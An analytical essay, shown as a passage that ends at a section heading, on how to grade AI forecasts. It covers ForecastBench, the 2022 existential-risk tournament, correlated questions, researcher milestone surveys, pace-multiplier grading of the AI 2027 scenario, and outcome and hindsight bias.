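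By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs the test, warned that its superforecaster data still dated from 2024 and that extrapolating from it becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more sharply. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough systems enter, one will pass the human score by chance. If ten systems are equally good and their errors are independent, the top scorer will on average look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is.

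Even a fair adjustment doesn't show where a forecaster's accuracy came from. GPT-4.5 was given the market's forecast for each market question, and its answers correlated with those forecasts at 0.994. On 26 of 122 questions, it repeated the market's number exactly. It easily beat a constant forecast of 50%, but the right baseline here is the market's forecast. *The copier line*, an unreviewed forum post from August 2026, applies that baseline to 527 ForecastBench entries. Of these, 437 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

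An uninformed guess scores 50% on ForecastBench's Brier Index, according to Epoch AI, but 0% on the skill scores used here. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that switching to the index did not change the rankings.

### How often the worse forecaster wins

Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability p of every event, and a rival always states a probability that is too high by d. On a question with outcome y (1 or 0), the rival's Brier score exceeds the first forecaster's by

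d² + 2d(p − y).

The average of y is p, so the expected difference is d². The standard deviation of the difference is 2d√(p(1 − p)), which equals d when p is 50%. At that probability, if the rival is off by ten percentage points, its expected disadvantage per question is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1, ten times as large.

Over 100 independent questions, the rival's expected disadvantage is one standard error, and the rival wins about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, the rival wins about 2% of the time. MacKay gives the same figures. Over 38 questions, the number that have settled in the 2022 tournament, the rival would win about 27% of the time. The rival wins this often despite a sizable error of ten points on every question, so a ranking based on a few dozen questions may easily put good forecasters in the wrong order.

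Prizes make this worse, because they change what people forecast. MacKay won his mathematics department's first World Cup prediction tournament in 2010. He was leading with a few games left, so he replaced his own probabilities with more cautious ones to protect his lead. The new probabilities were almost the same as the bookmakers', which the colleague in second place had been submitting all along. A forecaster who is behind has the opposite incentive, to take risks. MacKay's remedy is to collect every forecast before the first match.

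Paleka and colleagues think something similar could happen in tests of language models. Developers promote the system that comes first, and a system can come first by betting heavily on one hidden variable that affects many answers. A forecaster who is certain that AI progress will be very fast is making such a bet. In a fast year, this person may beat everyone who gave sensible probabilities to both fast and slower progress.

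### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then joined mixed groups and forecast again. They typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. Still, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the superforecasters nor the specialists changed their views much after four months of discussion.

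By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute graded the forecasts on them. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, with a typical score 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, or at about the third percentile.

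Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that move slowly. A forecast of no change is hard to beat on such questions, and forecasters who expect a notable change can easily do worse.

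Taking the median of the forecasts from all 169 well-informed participants raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. If individual scores followed a bell curve, the median forecast would have ranked above roughly 84% of the individual forecasters. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation, which could apparently have matched it on these questions with far less work.

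The average does not show how each group did on AI. The institute lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three were language model scores on MATH (a set of competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects) and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the maths olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
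|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Maths olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so more. But both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

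The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Near-equal accuracy overall therefore doesn't mean that the two groups were equally good at forecasting AI, and a different mix of questions could have put either group ahead. The results also don't show that enthusiasm about technology is a good guide to forecasting, since it helped in only one of the two fields.

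### When outcomes share a cause

The four AI outcomes were not independent. Better language models raise scores on maths, reading and general knowledge at the same time, so a surprise on one test makes surprises on the others much more likely. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) gives about 3 in 100,000, but this overstates the evidence against their forecasts because it treats the outcomes as independent.

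In the extreme case, the olympiad gold could only have happened if the other three outcomes also happened. All four together would then be as likely as the gold alone, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%. The probability implied by their beliefs lies between 0.003% and 2.3%, but we can't tell where from their separate forecasts. Even 2.3% would be a bad miss, but it is about 740 times the figure from the first calculation.

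The same uncertainty affects the comparison between the groups. The specialists' four probabilities multiply to about 0.2%, so the outcomes favour the specialists over the superforecasters by a factor of 65 if they are independent. If they are fully linked, the factor is 8.6/2.3, or less than 4.

When outcomes are linked, even a forecaster who gives the right probabilities can end up with a poor record. Suppose that AI progress next year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each of twenty capabilities has a 77% chance of arriving in a fast year and a 23% chance in a slow one. Before the year starts, the right forecast for every capability is 50%. But about fifteen will arrive if the year is fast and about five if it is slow, so the forecaster will seem to have predicted far too little progress or far too much.

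In this model, the correlation between any two outcomes is about 0.3. To see how much information the twenty questions contain, let each result have variance σ² and let r be the correlation between every pair. The variance of the average of n results is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For independent results it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent results whose average would be equally uncertain:

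n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 count as 20/6.7, or about three.

| Correlation between outcomes | 20 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between each pair of questions is r, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, however many questions the organisers add. With a correlation of 0.1, a forecaster whose probabilities are always ten percentage points too high beats one with perfect probabilities about 38% of the time over 100 questions, compared with 16% if the questions are independent.

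This penalty applies when a forecaster's errors are all in the same direction, as when someone misjudges the overall pace of AI. It largely disappears for forecasts about which capabilities will come first. If a forecaster is ten points too high on half the questions and ten points too low on the other half, a year of fast progress helps on one half and hurts on the other, so the shared luck cancels out. One hundred questions then carry at least as much information as 100 independent ones. A single year can therefore show a good deal about whether someone knows that coding will improve before robotics, but it shows little about whether their general timeline is right, which is usually what people want to know.

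Meteorologists routinely correct for related errors. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) uses 61 forecasts made six days apart. At a range of 35 days, the errors of consecutive forecasts had a correlation of 0.08. A common correction for such a series would count the 61 forecasts as about 52 independent ones. The reduction is small because weather errors are related mainly to those just before and after them. By contrast, a change in the pace of AI progress can affect every open question at once.

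The correlation for AI questions is hard to measure because that requires many years of results, but graders can still avoid the worst mistakes. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that adding a near-copy of a question increases that event's weight in everyone's score. It suggests giving each block of related questions equal weight, so that five questions about maths benchmarks would count as one topic. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Good scores in both a year of fast AI progress and a year of slow progress are much better evidence of skill than twice as many good scores in one year.

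### Milestones from the researcher surveys

Two surveys of machine-learning researchers, from 2016 and 2019, provide a longer record. Respondents estimated when AI would reach milestones such as beating the best poker players or writing a bestseller. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) compared the number of milestones that the forecasts implied AI would reach by the start of 2022 with the number it had reached. Levermore (2023) graded the 2016 survey again a year later, using his own judgement of whether AI had reached each of 32 milestones.

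| Survey | Graded by | Period ends | Milestones expected | Milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Zhang and colleagues | January 2022 | 3.92 (95% interval 1 to 7) | 2 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | January 2022 | 1.65 (95% interval 0 to 4) | 1 |
| 2016 | Levermore | February 2023 | about 9 | 10 (90% interval 7 to 15) |

The first two rows suggest that researchers expected slightly too much, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues counted one milestone for poker and one for Atari video games. Both arrived before the dates to which the 2016 respondents had given a 50% chance, poker by about two years and Atari by more than thirteen. Because of the same bias towards early events, anyone who looked only at the milestones reached would conclude that researchers had been too cautious.

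Levermore's count is higher because he used a longer list, a later date and a different standard. The survey asked when a task would be "feasible" for a leading lab within a year, whether or not any lab tried it. Five of his ten successes involve answering questions, explaining things or writing code, which language models had recently learned to do. His verdicts are also open to dispute. He marked beating professionals at all Atari games as not reached, although Zhang and colleagues counted an Atari milestone as met in 2020.

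Levermore gave the researchers' median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. Lengthening the predicted wait for every milestone by a factor of 1.2 worsened the score to 0.25, and shortening every wait by the same factor worsened it to 0.24. Larger changes worsened it further. He takes this as modest support for the researchers' general expectations about the pace of progress. The support is only modest because all the milestones depend on the same few years of progress, so the test of overall pace is close to a single observation.

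A score of 0.21 is a skill score of about 16% relative to a constant forecast of 50%. But giving all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.216. The researchers' knowledge of which milestones would come first therefore barely improved the score. This is partly because Levermore rounded most forecasts down to 10% or 50%, which he says penalises the researchers unfairly.

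He also tested the order by randomly shuffling the forecasts among the milestones, which gave a score of 0.31. That was only one shuffle, and it scored worse than average. By his table, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about 11% of them do at least as well as the real forecasts. The researchers probably had some idea of the order, but 32 milestones are too few to be sure.

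The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. Respondents gave a median answer of ten years when asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance that AI could write a top-forty song, but a median of 27.5% when asked for the probability that it could do so within ten years. The score therefore depends partly on which wording the grader chooses.

### Does short-run accuracy support long-run views?

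Nobody can yet check forecasts about the distant future of AI, so people who need them look for forecasters with good records on nearer questions. There is some reason to do this, as Levermore quotes Dillon's view that forecasting skill seems to carry over from one topic to another. But Levermore had found no evidence either way on whether it carries over from short-term forecasts to long-term ones.

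The 2022 tournament was partly meant to test whether forecasting accuracy is related to views on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not hold noticeably different views on these risks.

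This result rules out a strong correlation between measured accuracy and long-run views, but skill itself could still be moderately correlated with those views. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.15, and wider if many people skipped questions. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and a belief about risk would appear as 0.15.

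Two features of the tournament make a relationship harder to see. Nearly all the participants were capable forecasters, and the effects of skill are hard to find among people who barely differ in it. Their scores also combined questions about AI with questions about climate technology and nuclear weapons. Someone who foresaw the rise in AI benchmark scores but wrongly expected cheap hydrogen would get an average score, even if only the AI forecast matters for judging AI risk.

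*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers that might have experiences of their own, reports a partly similar result. Respondents who were better at guessing their peers' answers mostly held the same views about digital minds as everyone else, but tended to expect faster growth. This is weaker evidence, because guessing colleagues' views is different from forecasting events, and the survey measured accuracy with only two questions.

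Zhang and colleagues found that respondents' milestone forecasts in the 2019 survey had no statistically significant correlation with their forecasts for human-level AI. If people who expect early milestones don't also expect early human-level AI, accurate milestone forecasts can't count for or against their long-run timelines. The long-run forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. People asked for the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked for its probability by a given year.

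The specialists in the tournament were more worried than the superforecasters about AI in the long run, and they also gave about two and a half times as much probability, on average, to the AI progress that occurred. If fast progress makes a catastrophe more likely, this progress gives some support to their greater worry. But a high estimate of risk also depends on beliefs about whether advanced AI would be hard to control and how governments would respond, which benchmark scores don't test. The superforecasters could therefore accept that they were wrong about the pace of progress and still keep a low estimate of the danger.

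The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. The result will favour the specialists by a factor of nine if he has, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 if he hasn't.

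## Grading a scenario by its pace

The scoring rules above need a probability, a range or at least a best guess for a quantity, but *AI 2027* is a story. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and within about a year this feedback produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

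The AI 2027 scenario attaches dates to revenue, benchmark scores, computing power and other measurable things, so a grader can compare the pace of real events with the scenario's. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this with data up to the end of 2025. It checks whether events were roughly following the scenario, concludes that they were, and estimates how much faster or slower they were moving. The last step of its method is to stretch or compress the rest of the forecast to match that pace.

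### The pace multiplier

A pace multiplier of 1 means progress matches the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. The simplest way to calculate the multiplier is to divide the time the scenario allowed for a change by the time the change took.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. *AI 2027* therefore predicted that the rise would take about two months, and it took about six, which is about one third of the predicted pace. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, gave the official grade for this item as 44% in a comment on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI. Dates given only to the month are not precise enough to explain the difference. Counted in days from publication, the ratio could be anything from 0.28 to 0.49, depending on the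 exact dates in June and October. Valuations also jump when investors agree on a new price, so postponing one funding round by a few weeks can change the grade.

If the world hasn't yet reached the predicted level, the grader finds when the scenario reached today's level and compares the time that took in the scenario with the time that has actually passed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score had risen to 74.5% by then, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain. By the end of the year it was 81%, so about 70% of the predicted gain had taken more than twice the time predicted for all of it.

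### How the weighting moves the headline

The headline estimate is that progress on quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It comes from averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Taken individually, the fifteen predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap arises because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged about 0.53 to give an overall mean of 0.75. If computing power were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four averaged 0.53, the mean would be 0.62, close to the headline figure.

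The authors prefer the lower figure because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and they can track capabilities directly. That is a good reason, and they published the other averages alongside the headline figure. The seven measures of the build-out are also far from independent of one another. But the authors explained their choice in the same post as the results, and it would have been more credible if they had announced the weighting in April 2025.

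The choice matters because the authors use the multiplier to predict dates. In the scenario, the "takeoff" from fully automated coding to superintelligence runs from the beginning of 2027 to the end of the year. To adjust each of these dates, they divide the time between April 2025 and that date by the pace, then count the result forward from April 2025.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
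| 58% (lowest category average) | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% (headline) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% (mean of individual predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% (median of individual predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The 65% row matches the authors' own range of late 2027 to mid-2029. Changing only the averaging method can move the start of the range by eleven months and the end by seventeen. The authors then used their model of AI progress to adjust for the slowdown they expected in the growth of computing power and research staff, which gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

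### Time horizons and research speed-up

METR's time horizon is the length of coding task that a model can complete, here with 80% success. The authors graded the pace of progress on this measure at 1.04 or 0.66, depending on which of two curves they compared it with. The 0.66 comes from the curve in the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. The 1.04 comes from a central example of the paths in their April 2025 model that reach a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, as the scenario does.

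A grader should use the published curve, including its error, to assess what readers were told. The corrected curve is the better test of whether the model behind the scenario was sound. If time horizons were one of five equally weighted categories, switching curves would change the overall average by almost eight percentage points.

The next grade could depend even more on the curve. For the end of 2026, the April 2025 model implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. In the authors' newer model, a path made to match the scenario's speed reaches about a year. One reader asked which of these was the prediction, a question worth answering before December. The Mythos preview in May had a horizon of roughly 3 hours. Reaching even the shorter figure, about 120 hours, by the end of the year would take more than five doublings in under eight months.

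The lowest grade, 17%, was for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software research at AI companies. Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, since the whole takeoff depends on AI accelerating its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. After the scenario was published, a METR trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, and the authors lowered their estimate of what uplift had been at that time. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. Lifland described the 17% as progress being "17% slower" than predicted, but that would be a pace of 0.83, which doesn't fit both authors' description of the uplift score as very low.

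An invented example shows how a lower starting point produces such a grade. Suppose a scenario has AI speeding up research by 10% at the start and 20% nine months later, and the grader later concludes that the true figures were 2% and 12%. The speed-up grew by ten points, as predicted. But the scenario reaches 12% after 1.8 months, so the pace is 1.8/9, or 0.2.

If growth continues at the same rate, the actual figure will reach 20% after about sixteen months, seven months late. Extrapolating from a pace of 0.2 would put that date at 45 months. The multiplier treats a fixed delay as a slower speed, so the predicted delay grows the further ahead it is extrapolated. Ignoring the item would also be wrong, because the lower starting point is a real reason to expect a later takeoff. Kokotajlo made a more modest claim in reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project, saying the grade was "arguably"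 too harsh. A fairer report would give the delay in months alongside the ratio.

### Later grades

Seven weeks after publishing the 65% grade, the authors moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", meaning AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

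In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may come from changes in method. The group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also left out a prediction about China's computing budget for lack of data and began estimating uplift separately for public and internal models. It would have had to apply the old method to the new data as well to measure how much progress had sped up.

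The largest error this time was on public attention to AI, where the survey the authors had chosen showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may be right, but a grader should still count the error and propose a different measure for next time.

Kokotajlo's best single estimate of the pace was 75%, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would put it in early 2028. He found it encouraging that three other methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he supplied the estimates for all three and those estimates feed into the same model. The authors also say their estimates may be subconsciously biased, though they tried not to look at the results before making them.

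The evidence changed again in November, after METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how the company uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

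Five days after that report, the AI Futures Project published an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as writing that, if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario had been out for nineteen months, so reaching its 24-month mark means a pace of 24/19, or about 1.3 times the scenario's. In February, uplift, a closely related quantity, had been moving at 17% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median date for an AI that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027.

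This is one measure at one company, so it can't replace the earlier averages. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the most important evidence redacted, so outsiders can't check the measure properly. An Anthropic co-founder said the data was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

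Evidence from the same month in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggests slower progress. It uses OpenAI data on the tasks its staff give to AI. The length of those tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than on the scenario's curve. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. AI progress could therefore be close to the scenario's pace on benchmarks but well behind it in real work, in which case an average of the two would not describe either accurately.

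### Objections to the method

The multiplier can't measure calibration, because the path has no probabilities attached. Kokotajlo publishes probabilities separately, and a grader can score those. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one reported in November. If the acceleration is real, that forecast gets a poor log score of 3.2, even though the same news made the scenario look better.

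A scenario is also only one path among many. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has an 11% chance, so some of its steps will probably be wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that nearly all the team thought 2027 was close to the single most likely year for the takeoff. The story did not simply use the most likely event at each point, because that would have left too few surprises.

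The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Reaching that milestone in 2030 instead of March 2027 would mean progressing at 34% to 40% of the scenario's pace. The 65% measured in February was slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland's median implied, so it didn't prove that all the scenario's authors had expected too much.

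The verdicts on qualitative predictions are more subjective. The authors, who were grading their own work, judged most of these predictions to be on pace. They also recorded some misses. They had predicted that OpenBrain's rivals would be three to nine months behind, but they thought the actual lead among top American companies was two months at most. They called one success an easy prediction because it was already true at publication.

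Readers of the AI Futures Project found other weak points. One complained that the scenario's phrase "frequently updated" could mean daily or every few months, and that the authors hadn't said which company held the lead they were grading. Kokotajlo agreed with most of this, but said continual learning appears in the story only in early 2027. Another reader noticed that on the project's own graph, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 seemed to need an 80% time horizon of a week to a month. No public model was near that, yet the authors had marked most passages about Agent-1 as correct.

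Outside graders have tried checking the scenario claim by claim. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written six months after the scenario came out, includes a computer-use score that was higher than the scenario projected for August 2025 but wasn't reached until 3 October. Calling this result "ahead" or "behind" would leave out either the score or the date, so the record should include both.

Another possible format comes from *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which reviews *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. The review marks three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later. This format would suit the mid-2026 section of *AI 2027*, titled "China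 Wakes Up". The AI Futures Project called that section "more of a miss" because China did not appear to have merged its AI projects, although the estimated gap of about six months between Chinese and American models was roughly right.

Extending the multiplier assumes that the ratio between real and predicted speed stays the same, but it has already changed for individual items. A few months after the valuation item scored 44%, Lifland reported that valuations were about on trend, close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026.

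The assumption is hardest to defend for the takeoff. One commenter on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which AI improves fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which it then leaps ahead. Good grades for the first story don't show that the second will follow at any speed. People who expect AI to run into practical obstacles could have predicted much of the same progress for 2025.

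Lifland answered that plenty of evidence should distinguish these views before the takeoff, but that people will have to interpret it carefully and may not change their minds without obvious, conclusive evidence. Uplift is a good candidate for such evidence because it measures the feedback that the second story depends on. Even so, the authors wrote in February that by the end of 2026 it would probably still be difficult to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

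### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Much of the interest in *AI 2027* came from the success of an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, instead of mid-2024 as he had predicted. AI reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 instead of the predicted 2025. The predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote this praise in April 2025, also helped write *AI 2027*, and more than a year of the earlier scenario was still to come.

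The pace multiplier gives odd results here. The chip controls arrived at about 2.5 times the predicted pace and the Diplomacy result at about three times. The predicted propaganda never arrived, so its pace is zero. An average of the three would suggest that the world was moving well ahead of the scenario, and would hide the fact that one of the events did not happen. Kokotajlo has since said that AI propaganda was less effective than he had feared. Second Thoughts took this as a comment on *AI 2027*, and he had to explain that he meant the 2021 post.

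How much credit Kokotajlo deserves depends on what other informed people expected in 2021. Few people followed language models closely then. Those who did may have found parts of his post unsurprising, but most others would have thought it extreme. The nearest systematic evidence is from a year later, when even the specialists in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The tournament's questions don't directly test his claims, but the answers suggest that rapid progress was far from the standard forecast. Alexander wrote that the team did not expect to get "as lucky as last time".

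A closer comparison for *AI 2027* is the AI Digest survey, whose respondents had forecast some of the same things a few months earlier. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. *AI 2027* was further off, with a forecast of 85% by the middle of the year. It did much better than the survey on revenue. It forecast $18 billion a year for the leading company, close to OpenAI's actual revenue of about $20 billion, while the survey's median forecast for the AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the true total.

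## Judging the reasoning apart from the outcome

The AI Digest survey's median forecast of AI companies' revenue was about half the true figure, while *AI 2027*'s forecast for the leading company was close. The outcome shows which forecast was more accurate, but not which was better reasoned, because good and bad arguments can both lead to right or wrong forecasts.

| Reasoning | Forecast | Example |
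|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | Russell and Norvig extended thirty years of chess ratings and predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. |
| Sound | Wrong | Survey respondents expected about 88% on SWE-bench Verified, partly because AI companies were working hard to raise their scores. They were, but the best score was 80.9%. |
| Unsound | Right | Someone (invented) was sure that OpenAI's rating for weapons risk would rise because models would soon invent new kinds of weapon. The rating rose because models could help novices. |
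| Unsound | Wrong | Someone else (also invented) thought the rating was unlikely to rise because models couldn't invent new kinds of weapon, and forgot that help for novices also counted. |

If graders look only at outcomes, someone who correctly predicted new kinds of weapon from a bad argument gets a good mark and has no reason to drop the argument.

### How the outcome affects the judgement

It is hard to judge an argument separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and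 −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched cases, good outcomes raised the rating by 0.70.

Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death.

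People show outcome bias even when they reject it in principle. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still rated successes higher than failures. In the replication, the 44 people who thought outcomes shouldn't count rated successes at 1.71 and failures at 0.96. Most of the other participants thought outcomes should count.

Outcomes can be legitimate evidence about a decision. If a grader doesn't know what a physician knew, a patient's death makes it a little more likely that the physician missed a warning sign. Baron and Hershey ruled this out in an experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although he couldn't have known where the wheel would stop.

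When a forecaster has published a full rationale, the outcome should count for less in judging their reasoning, because the grader can read the argument itself. If they published only a number, the outcome is most of the evidence about how they reached it.

A related problem is hindsight bias: once people know what happened, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic experiments from 1975. Students read a short account of, for example, a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave probabilities for four possible endings. Some students read only the account. The others also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one, and different groups got different endings.

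Students who weren't told how the story ended gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across all the stories, reporting an ending raised its probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The increase was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and 8.7 points when he asked students to guess the answers of people who didn't know.

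Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, one set of students rated its relevance at 5.78 if they thought the British had won and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had. Someone grading a rationale may therefore fault the forecaster for missing evidence that seems important only because of what happened next.

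The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failures. But precautions take little effort. A grader can rate the rationales before the questions settle, or give them to readers who don't know the outcomes. It also helps if forecasters write down their reasons when they make their forecasts. In a separate study that Fischhoff describes, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened.

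Writing predictions down may not remove hindsight bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes Blank and colleagues (2026) as saying that researchers have taken for granted that registering predictions in advance does so.

### How little one outcome can show

Even an unbiased grader learns little from a single outcome. Say one forecasting method gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 40%. If the event happens, the outcome favours the first method by 0.70/0.40, or 1.75 to 1. If it doesn't, the outcome favours the second by 0.60/0.30, or 2 to 1. A grader who had read both arguments beforehand and thought the second method three times as likely to be the better one should still prefer it by about 1.7 to 1 if the event happens.

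If 70% is the correct probability, each question changes the natural logarithm of the odds by an average of

0.7 × ln 1.75 + 0.3 × ln 0.5 = 0.184

in favour of the first method. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of 3.0, so reaching them takes about sixteen independent questions on average. Even after sixteen questions, there is a 7% chance that the outcomes favour the wrong method. If the methods gave 70% and 60%, the grader would need about 140 questions. AI questions often share causes, which raises these numbers further.

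A grader can sometimes learn more by reading the rationale. It takes only a few minutes to notice that an argument covers just half of a definition.

### Four tests of an argument

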